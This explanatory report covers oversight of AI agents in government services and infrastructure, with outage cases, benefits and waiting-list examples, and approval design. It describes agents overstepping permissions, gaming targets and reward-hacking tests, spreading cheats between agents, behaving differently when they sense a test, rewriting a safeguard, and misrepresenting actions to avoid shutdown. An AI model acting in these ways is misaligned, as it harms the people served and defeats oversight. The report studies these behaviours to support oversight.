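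The laptop calculation leaves out how false alarms affect staff. After 100 of them, a help desk worker is likely to reconnect the next laptop without looking closely, and it may be the one with the intruder. In doubtful cases, the works could use a shorter and milder restriction, such as blocking the laptop's access to servers while letting its owner keep working on local files. An analyst could then review the 101 cases in about eight and a half hours, at five minutes each. A large network may produce 10,000 alerts in a day, so she would have little time for anything else.

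### The outages of November 2026

A defence can also fail during repair. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how several large organisations lost services within a week in mid-November 2026. Microsoft's email and other office services failed worldwide from 11 November. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase's banking services were delayed on 16 November, and Apple lost several services the next day.

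On 17 November an internal network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communication also failed. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the disruption lasted three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed it to patches for PHP, a widely used programming language, after which some systems did not restart as expected. Toropin and Tucker (2026) reported in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* that the NSA described the event as a problem during "scheduled routine maintenance".

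Both descriptions can be true, because an agency can schedule a patch and still install it sooner than it would like. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, and organisations were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use them. Haste is therefore a plausible cause of the NSA's outage, but Clayton blamed the patches rather than the speed of the work. Matishak (2026) adds in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw the agency's patch was meant to fix.

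The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them. The causes they gave were quite different, though they may prefer to blame accidents rather than attacks. Microsoft described a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer, and said that AI agents were not responsible. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Senator Mark Warner saw good reason to believe that efforts to make systems safer had unintentionally caused the disruptions. The evidence for that is fairly strong at the NSA but weak elsewhere. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that a cyberattack did breach an unclassified CIA system that month, but they list it separately from the technical failures.

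During such a week, a bad update and an attack can look alike at first to staff on duty, because both stop computers from responding. After a bad update, staff want to reverse it and get everything back online, but after an attack they may need to keep machines disconnected and preserve the evidence. An agent that mistook the NSA's failed restarts for sabotage and disconnected more computers would have prolonged the outage.

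Agents that install patches could also spread a fault faster than people do. Suppose a patch stops 2% of an agency's 5,000 computers from restarting. An agent that patches all of them overnight leaves 100 unusable by morning. If it patches 100 computers first and waits, there is an 87% chance that at least one fails to restart, and staff can investigate before the agent continues. The other 4,900 remain exposed to attackers during the wait, so a person should decide how long it lasts. Such a trial would not have caught Microsoft's defect, which stayed hidden for months.

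The NSA staggered its employees' arrival times because logging in put the most strain on the recovering network, according to a source quoted by Matishak. An agent that reconnected everyone as soon as the servers responded could have overloaded them again.

### Who is told and who may order a shutdown

Agents from several organisations may work on the same incident. Suppose the water works' agent blocks an internet address with suspicious traffic. The address belongs to the company that supplied the pumps, whose agent uses it for remote support. The supplier's agent loses its connection and tries a different one. No attack is under way, but a government agent that monitors many utilities interprets the new connection as a sign that one is spreading, and tells the other utilities to block the supplier as well. Every utility has now blocked the company it would call for help with its pumps.

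One person has to be in charge of the response, and it should normally be someone at the plant, because only its staff know what the pumps are doing. The British plans for Cyber Shield similarly describe agents that run national operations "under the control of individual organizations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. The NCSC also envisages agents that find and fix weaknesses without necessarily needing human intervention, Computer Weekly reports. These aims are compatible only if each operator decides in advance which fixes it will accept automatically.

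Control-room operators should be the first to know about an incident, before an agent disconnects anything they use. The law also sets deadlines for telling the authorities. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, operators of essential services must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data. Australia gives operators of critical infrastructure 12 hours to report an attack that is having a significant impact on the service. An intrusion like the one in Monterrey, which was part of a campaign that also stole civilian records, could require reports to more than one authority.

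These periods start when the operator becomes aware of the incident. If an agent detects it at 2 a.m. and nobody reads the alert until 8 a.m., a regulator might reasonably count those six hours. But if every alert counted as awareness, the works in the earlier example would file about 100 false reports for each real one. The works can avoid both problems by having the agent wake someone whenever it disconnects a server or finds signs of an intruder near the plant. The agent can also draft the report, as long as a person checks it before it goes out.

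An operator can usually shut down its own plant, but a supplier can do so only if its contract allows it, and a government needs legal authority. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 lets the home affairs minister authorise orders to an operator that is unwilling or unable to deal with a serious incident. As a last resort, the Australian Signals Directorate can intervene directly if the prime minister and the defence minister agree. The Act gives these powers to named office-holders, so an AI agent working for the government could recommend an order but not issue one.

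An instruction to "disconnect the waterworks" could mean cutting its internet connection or stopping its pumps. Government staff should give the order to a person at the waterworks, who can ask which they mean and tell them what will happen to the water supply. That person also needs the authority to stop both the supplier's agent and the waterworks' own agent at any hour, and a telephone that does not depend on the network under attack.

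## Agents that reach a goal in an unintended way

An AI agent can do harm even when nobody has attacked it and it is following its instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent told to maximise a computer system's uptime, the share of time it is running. Security updates require restarts, so the agent turns off the updates, which improves uptime but makes the system easier to break into. This is specification gaming, which means meeting a stated target in a way that defeats its purpose.

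Public bodies are especially exposed to agents that reach a goal in an unintended way, because their real aims are hard to measure. A benefits office exists to pay the right people the right amount, but ministers usually set targets for things that are easier to count, such as waiting times, the size of the backlog or the amount of fraud recovered. These are proxies, measures that stand in for the real aim. A hospital can shorten its waiting times by taking patients off the list instead of treating them sooner, and a fraud team can recover more money by accusing people who are unlikely to defend themselves instead of catching more fraud.

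Companies use proxies too, but they eventually notice a problem when sales fall. A benefits office gets no such warning, because its figures improve when a claimant gives up.

### A backlog that shrinks for the wrong reason

Suppose a benefits office has 4,000 claims waiting. It receives 1,000 new claims a month and finishes 1,000. Of those, it decides 900 and closes 100 as "incomplete" because the claimant never sent a necessary document. The office then gives an agent the task of cutting the backlog. Next month's backlog will be

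*B* + *A* − *C*

where *B* is the present backlog, *A* the number of new claims and *C* the number of claims finished. A claim closed without a decision reduces the backlog by exactly as much as one that ends in a payment.

The agent is allowed to ask claimants for documents and to close a file after 14 days without a reply. It begins asking for payslips that the office already has. Many claimants miss the message, and the agent closes an extra 1,000 files a month as incomplete, while the number of claims decided stays at 900. Half of those claimants apply again and the other half give up. The backlog therefore falls by 500 a month, and after three months 1,500 people have abandoned their claims although nobody found them ineligible.

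| Measure | Before | With the agent | Does it reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims waiting | 4,000 | 2,500 after three months | No |
| Expected wait for a new claim | 4 months | About 5 weeks | No |
| Errors among decided claims | 3% | 3% | No |
| Finished claims closed as incomplete | 10% | 55% | Partly, but managers may blame claimants |
| People with closed claims who apply again | 10% | 46% | Yes |
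| Closed files in which the office already had the document | 0 in 100 | 91 in 100 | Yes |

Searching the logs for forbidden actions would find nothing, because the agent had permission for every request and closure. Appeals would also reveal little, because a letter asking for a payslip doesn't look like a refusal.

The surest check is to read some closed files. The fault is so common that ten picked at random would almost certainly show it. The office should also measure each person's wait from their first application, so that reapplying does not restart the count. It should not make "fewer repeat applications" the agent's next target, because the agent could meet it by discouraging people from reapplying.

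### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a personal AI assistant had harmed a stranger. A man identified as Andrew was using OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model run errands online, to book his gym classes. According to Information Age, the assistant got around the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. The assistant removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. When he asked it to put the other customer back, it could not.

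The booking system did not check whether a user had the right to cancel someone else's place. Andrew's story is plausible, since it requires only a badly protected website and an agent that treats a question as an instruction. Many readers doubted it because he works for a company that sells AI products.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said the next day that the assistant had completed the task in a way that Andrew had not explicitly approved and that the assistant could not reverse. The agency cited the case as an example of specification gaming. It advised people to keep a human in the loop, particularly when an agent's actions may affect other users. It also warned organisations that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in online services quickly and at scale.

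The other customer lost a place in a queue for a gym class and could join a different gym. Suppose that a family has waited six years for a council flat, and another applicant's assistant deletes the family's entry. The council never decided to remove them, so they should keep their legal claim to a place. But they may discover the deletion only after the council has let the flat to someone else, who has done nothing wrong. A hospital patient whose entry disappears may simply think the wait is long. The hospital can put her back on the list, but it can't undo the harm from the months when her illness got worse.

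A check on who may cancel a booking would have stopped Andrew's assistant, but not a hospital's own agent, which needs permission to take patients off the waiting list when they have moved away or no longer want treatment. If managers told that agent to shorten waiting times, it might remove everyone who failed to answer one text message. The hospital would need to define the valid reasons for removal and have ordinary software block any removal without one.

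### How often current models overstep

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading developers would usually reject such behaviour. Developers' tests partly support this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, describes tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.4% of tests, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions on when to ask for the user's approval reduced the rates to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the rates should be lower in ordinary office work.

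In another test, the model encountered a barrier that it was supposed to respect, such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own staff, using simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra in 34 of them (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, GPT-6 Astra rewrote a safeguard against releasing software from an unreviewed branch so that it allowed an exception. In another, it set up a helper to run every hour, with more permissions than the job required, and turned off approval for individual actions.

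OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding mainly to overeagerness and to an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. A public body cannot work on that assumption, so a benefits agent should be allowed to close a claim only on listed grounds.

Explicit limits help. Britain's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation that appeared to have internet access. According to the system card, the model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The model often considered that it might be in a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

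Some models have gone beyond their assigned tasks outside simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a British test in which Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access and turned off the model's cyber safeguards, so the case does not show how the model behaves in ordinary use. After several such incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

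### Cheating that spreads between agents

Those tests mostly examined agents one at a time, but a public body may run many agents that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what happens when one of them cheats. It reports 17 preregistered experiments, whose methods Vaid fixed in advance, with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass every test. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Agents that cheated typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

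| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always marked as rejected | 34% |

The cheating carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect disappeared.

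Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first of two problems, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, which suggests that the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

Warnings from honest agents worked best early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Behavior also depended on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline percentages mainly reflect that model's behavior.

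Agents have also passed methods to one another without a researcher supplying the first example. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they left one another messages containing login details and ways to exploit the test systems. Researchers unknowingly wiped the messages while dealing with a server outage. Within two days, the agents had found another way to communicate.

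Linked public services resemble Vaid's experiments in some ways. They often use a common record, and software may mark a file "completed" without checking how the agent completed it. An agent that looks up similar claims would then find the backlog agent's wrongful closures among the accepted examples. A target that an agent cannot meet honestly also resembles the faulty test.

But the study differs from government services in important ways. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Vaid's agents could read their teammates' code, whereas a school-meals agent normally receives a housing agent's result without seeing how the housing agent reached it. The services may also use different models, some less prone to copying.

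A benefits office could reduce the risk by starting each claim in a new conversation and blocking agents' access to closed files until someone has checked them. Marking a bad closure as reversed may not be enough, since in Vaid's study a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. The office could instead hide such files from its agents while keeping them for appeals, though Vaid has not tested whether removing a cheat stops it from spreading.

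### Officials game targets too

People gamed public targets long before AI agents existed. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found that about 1,700 veterans waiting for a primary care appointment at the Phoenix hospital were missing from the official list, which made the hospital's waits look shorter than they were. A fair comparison for an agent is a real office under pressure, and some agents might do better.

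Agents' work is also easier to check afterwards than people's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million. No hospital could re-examine its clerks' work on that scale. The search found no incidents as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about, but an earlier search had missed one of those four because the AI agents running it overlooked a set of relevant records.

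Many failures also look more like ordinary mistakes than shortcuts. The monitoring model in OpenAI's replay flagged less serious problems in 13.6% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks, more than 200 times as often as serious ones. Most misbehaviour of this kind is minor, such as overstating confidence or success. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made that description false.

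These are good reasons not to treat every bad outcome as gaming, but scale is still a problem. Clerks in different offices game targets in different ways, and some refuse or report their colleagues, whereas one agent could apply the same shortcut in every office on the same night. Even a rate of 0.063%, if it held for benefits work, would mean about 630 serious cases in a million tasks.

### Telling a mistake from a shortcut

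How the office can prevent further closures depends on why the agent closed a woman's claim. If the agent asked for her payslip because the link to the tax register was broken, engineers can repair the link. If it was closing claims to meet the backlog target, it may find another way to close them unless the office changes the target.

The direction of the errors is one clue to their cause. An agent that misreads documents should sometimes accept an incomplete file. If 98 of 100 errors reduce the backlog, the target is a likely cause, but this is not conclusive because a broken link would also produce errors in only one direction.

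A better test is to run the same claims again with only the backlog target removed from the instructions. If the share of files closed as incomplete fell from 55% to about 10%, the target would be the cause. If it stayed at 55%, the office could supply the missing tax data and run the claims again. The office could also check the logs to see whether the agent had already opened the payslip when it asked for another copy.

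OpenAI acknowledges that it can be hard to tell honest mistakes from strategic behaviour by looking only at a model's actions, and that the model's written reasoning can help. But it also found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so an innocent explanation there is weak evidence of an honest mistake.

Reruns also have a weakness, because a model may behave differently when a task looks like a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line described the task as part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding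 that, in 43% of audit records for the related Claude Mythos 5.2, signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a concrete choice.

The office should therefore rerun real claims with their ordinary wording and nothing that labels them as a test. OpenAI's replay of past tasks came fairly close to looking real. A second model, asked to pick the genuine record from each pair, chose the replay 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. If wrongful closures are common in live work but rare in the reruns, the office should rely on the live figures.

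## Approval, review and staged autonomy

A benefits office that relies on live figures discovers wrongful closures only after people have lost money. It could instead require an official to approve each of the agent's actions, or start that way and loosen control as evidence accumulates. It needs better evidence for this than a company does, because a company can test an agent on customers who volunteer and can leave, while the office would be testing it on people who have nowhere else to claim.

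### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The paper sorts the risks of agents into five classes.

| Class of risk | What goes wrong | Example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
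| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | The procurement agent whose access let an attacker approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up badly | The support agent whose permissions the system checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful or deceptive way | The agent that turned off security updates to avoid restarts |
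| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system slows down, then accept one another's false results |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents wrongly approve a payment, and their separate logs don't show which one erred |

The agencies recommend controls for each stage of an agent's life cycle. Designers should include points at which a person can watch, interrupt or approve the work, and should prevent an agent cleared for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. Developers should test the agent at several levels of autonomy and keep earlier versions so they can go back to one that behaved well. At deployment, the organisation should start with narrow access, widen it in steps and withdraw it after failures. An agent that is unsure should stop and ask a person.

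Once the agent is in use, staff should monitor its intermediate steps as well as its results. A person should approve any action that has a large effect or is hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are, because if the agent decided this itself, it could avoid approval by classifying an action as minor. The agencies also want organisations to test whether the agent can get around its monitors and approval steps.

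Some recommended controls use additional agents. For example, several agents might have to agree on an action with moderate stakes, and a person might also have to approve one with high stakes. But agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake.

Overall, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices, tests and standards mature. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs to exist. The guidance is voluntary, and because it includes controls for high-stakes actions, the agencies seem to expect some organisations to go further than they advise.

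### Why some governments go further

Ukraine's Diia.AI already handles fines, and the United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its government services to agents within two years. The US state of Utah lets AI systems prescribe some medicines. Its Department of Commerce argues that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare, and that trials of up to 12 months provide evidence before the state permanently changes its laws.

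Cybersecurity agencies deal with the harm from breaches and failures, while a health or benefits department also deals with the harm to people who wait too long for help. If an agent processes claims in a day instead of two months, banning it also harms people, though they are harder to identify than those harmed by an error.

Utah's argument about evidence is stronger than its argument about access. A shortage of doctors shows that people need help, but not that an AI system will help them safely. Trials can provide evidence of safety, and a government that never ran one would have little basis for relaxing the low-risk rule. But much of this evidence can come from trials in which the AI only gives advice, like those proposed for power grids, and the Five Eyes guidance would allow such trials more easily.

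It is hard to tell how many governments have gone this far. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) finds that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government, but that figure covers every kind of AI.

### The cost of approving everything

Suppose an agency's agent takes 20,000 actions a day, and an official needs two minutes to check each one. If reviewers work eight hours a day, the agency needs

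20,000 × 2 / (60 × 8) ≈ 83

full-time reviewers. If breaks and meetings leave each reviewer six hours for checking, it needs 111. An agency with only seven reviewers could still approve everything, but they would have about ten seconds for each action, the same as the official who approved the hardship waiver described earlier.

The agency would do better to spend its reviewers' time where errors matter most. If 2% of the actions stop a payment or are otherwise serious, about eight people could spend ten minutes on each of those 400 cases a day. One more person could check a random 1% of the other actions at two minutes each. This would take nine people instead of the 83 needed under the original plan, and the serious cases would get a more thorough review. The weakness is that more than 19,000 actions a day would take effect without review, so the agency has to be right about which actions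 are minor.

### How often reviewers accept wrong advice

Reviewers with enough time still miss errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

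Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed a course on using AI. Doctors given correct advice by a language model scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given wrong advice in half of their cases scored 73%.

Evidence from government is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is a reason to doubt that officials defer to computers more than to people, but it should not reassure agencies much, because people can also follow human experts too readily.

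None of these experiments tested officials who supervise an agent all day, so the exact rates may not carry over. If 1% of the 20,000 actions were wrong and reviewers caught half of the errors, 100 wrong actions a day would still take effect with human approval. An agency can measure its own rate by mixing in proposals that it knows to be wrong and counting how many its reviewers reject. This test needs software that blocks the planted proposals even if a reviewer approves them.

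Reviewers may also become worse at the work they check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

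As with drug reviewers, the agency can slow this loss and help new officials learn by having people decide some cases before they see the agent's proposal.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Staged autonomy means starting an agent under close control and loosening that control as the agent meets set standards. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an example, a pilot that began in October 2026. An app from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments to adults who sign up. It examines patients' answers to medical questions and photographs of their faces, then chooses from treatments that doctors approved in advance. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

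| Stage | Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews the prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample each week |

Accounts of the thresholds differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's wording could mean that the second stage covers 500 additional patients, while *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) counts prescriptions instead of patients. The unit matters because the pilot includes refills, and five prescriptions for one patient reveal less about how the system handles new patients than one prescription for each of five patients.

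A company runs the app, and Utah has waived some state licensing rules for that company for 12 months. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from excluding liability for medical harm in its terms of service. State officials cannot waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the app may be a medical device that needs federal review.

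In an older pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, for $4 each according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of it only after it went live, and argued that every refill requires a clinician to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works.

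The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that the AI had to make those checks itself and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The doctor's approval was a good reason not to stop the pilot that week, but it does not answer the board's concern about later phases, when doctors see only a sample of renewals.

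The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* shows that the state has since tightened its rules. The Doctronic system could originally advance after 250 renewals in total, but it now needs 250 for each group of medicines. The office also removed two drugs from the list. A system that misses a benchmark does not advance, and the state can end a pilot at any time for any reason.

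Acne patients choose to take part and can see a doctor instead. A benefits agency that copied this design would have to choose its first 100 claimants, who might not want to take part. It could make the trial fairer by asking for volunteers and letting anyone have an official handle their case instead, although volunteers may have simpler cases than other claimants.

### What a clean record proves

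Suppose reviewers check *n* cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, and one case does not affect another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*

By the statistical rule of three, a system that handles 500 cases without an error has a true error rate below about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. A system with a higher rate would produce such a run less than one time in 20.

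| Clean cases | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors in 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The true rate could be much lower than these limits, or zero. But a rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne cream but not for stopping someone's rent support. The agency should first choose the error rate it can tolerate, then calculate the number of cases from that.

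The rule also shows why Utah's change to the Doctronic threshold was an improvement. If 250 clean renewals were spread evenly over ten groups of medicines, each group would have only 25, and the error rate in any one group could still be as high as about 12%.

Real records usually include some disagreements between clinicians and the AI system. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, so among 500 patients there could be almost 20 disagreements. Some would be errors and others would be differences of preference, as two doctors may choose different creams. Someone has to separate the two before counting errors, and the company behind the system should not do this alone. In the Doctronic pilot, reviewers use an established scoring method to assess the risk of each disagreement.

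Test results have the same limits. *Prescription Refills by AI* cites Doctronic's figure that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The AI disagreed with doctors in four cases, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 1.8%. Urgent care also differs from renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a renewal will be wrong.

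If reviewers notice only a share *s* of the errors, the evidence weakens further and the limit rises to 3 / (*n* × *s*). For example, if they catch half, 500 apparently clean cases count as only 250, and the error rate could be as high as 1.2%.

### When the count starts again

The rule of three assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that the same system handles them. If the supplier replaces the language model, the 500 clean cases come from a system that the agency no longer uses. The new model may be better overall and still fail on a type of letter that the old one handled correctly. New instructions, tools or data sources can have the same effect.

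An agent's record on one kind of case may also be weak evidence of how well it will handle another. For example, a clean record on claims from employees does not show that an agent can handle claims from the self-employed, whose income varies from month to month. Similarly, if Nolla Health added pills to its app, its record with creams would be poor evidence that the pills were safe.

The agency can shorten the repeated trial by running the new model on the old cases and comparing its decisions with the reviewed ones. Reviewers then need to look closely only at the differences. This may justify a shorter approval period, but the agency should not skip it, because old cases contain no new kinds of problem.

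Weekly samples are slow to reveal a change. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 cases a week and an update raises the error rate to 2%. The chance that one week's sample contains an error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the chance of finding at least one error within four weeks is about 80%. An agency that learns of an update only from its samples could make wrong decisions for a month before anyone notices. It should require the supplier to announce updates in advance, and go back to having a person approve every decision when one arrives.

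### Approval as a single event

Many public bodies are organised to approve a project once rather than supervise it continuously. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one local authority. Project teams consulted the data protection or security unit about specific changes, such as a new project, type of data or feature. Oversight generally ended once the unit had agreed.

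Some officials described their relationship with these units as adversarial, and a few said teams reduced a project's scope before showing it to the units. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI. Officials who had worked in mixed teams, with compliance experts involved throughout, reported smoother projects.

Six interviews can show that such arrangements exist, but not how common they are. The officials all worked in Germany, and Schmitz recruited them through an AI course he coordinated, so they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The interviews concerned oversight of digital projects in general. They support the warning that one-off approval fits agents badly, but they do not show that continuous oversight works better. One-off approval is a problem because a supplier's model update can change an agent without the project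 team doing anything that would trigger a review.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend central coordination, but would have the departments that use the agents do much of the daily supervision. A caseworker is more likely than a security specialist to notice that an agent has misread a tenancy agreement. But the officials said that staff outside digital units were overloaded and regarded supervising imperfect software as an extra burden. An agency that adopts this recommendation has to give caseworkers time to supervise the agents.

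Governments have begun to write frameworks specifically for agents. Singapore's framework, which IMDA published in January 2026, is voluntary and applies to companies as well as public bodies. IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before using it, make named people accountable, apply technical controls throughout, and give users the information they need. It also recommends checking whether human approval works. Unlike the Five Eyes agencies, IMDA does not advise organisations to confine agents to low-risk tasks.

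The OECD also has a Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, under its committee of senior digital officials. In a September 2026 post for the OECD, the group explained that its members come from governments with different laws and technical capacities, and want to work out what governing with agents should look like in practice. The group is at an early stage, and the post gives its members' own views, not OECD policy.

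### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

Several people may need the power to stop an agent. A caseworker should be able to stop it working on one file, and a duty manager should be able to stop it everywhere without waiting for a committee. The supplier can cut off the model, and a court or regulator may order the agency to stop using the agent. Each agency should write down who holds which of these powers, including at night, and should not penalise a manager who stops the agent over what turns out to be a false alarm.

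An agency must be able to stop an AI agent without the agent's cooperation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. Cancelling the agent's credentials is more reliable than telling it to stop, because the databases will then reject its requests whatever it does. The agency using the agent also has to cancel the credentials of any helpers the agent has started.

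Stopping the agent prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the agent spreads its 20,000 actions evenly over 24 hours and staff notice a fault after three hours, they have 2,500 actions to check. Staff can easily reverse some of these in the database, but the effects on people's lives are much harder to reverse.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain | How to allow time |
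|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rent support | Restore it and pay the arrears | An eviction | Send notice before the payment stops |
| Paying the wrong person | Ask for the money back | The money may be gone | Hold payments to new bank accounts |
| Deleting a waiting-list entry | Restore it from a backup | Someone else has taken the place | Mark the entry as inactive first |
| Changing a chemical dose | Restore the old dose | Treated water has left the plant | Limit the size of each change |

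A day's delay between an agent's decision and its effect is often useful because staff who find a fault in that time can cancel the decision before it does harm. Delay can itself do harm when the action helps someone, so an agency could delay decisions to stop benefits and let decisions to pay them go ahead.

To reverse only the agent's mistakes, staff need the same records as an appeal body and the value that each action replaced. Restoring a backup would also erase correct decisions. Staff also have to look for tasks the agent left half-finished, such as a letter about a payment that it never sent.

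Someone also has to provide the service while the agent is off. When a Utah pilot ends, the ordinary rules apply again and patients go back to doctors, who have been working all along. An agency that has replaced its caseworkers has no staff to take over. If each action takes a person ten minutes, 20,000 actions a day would require about 417 staff working eight-hour days. An agency that kept 40 trained people could handle 1,920 a day, about a tenth of the total.

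A benefits agency has to keep paying people during an outage, whereas a company could stop taking orders until the agent was working again. The agency should decide in advance which tenth of the work comes first, such as new claims from people with no money. Existing payments can continue at their last amount under ordinary software, and routine reviews can wait. The 40 people need regular practice on real cases so that they still know how to do the work when an outage happens.
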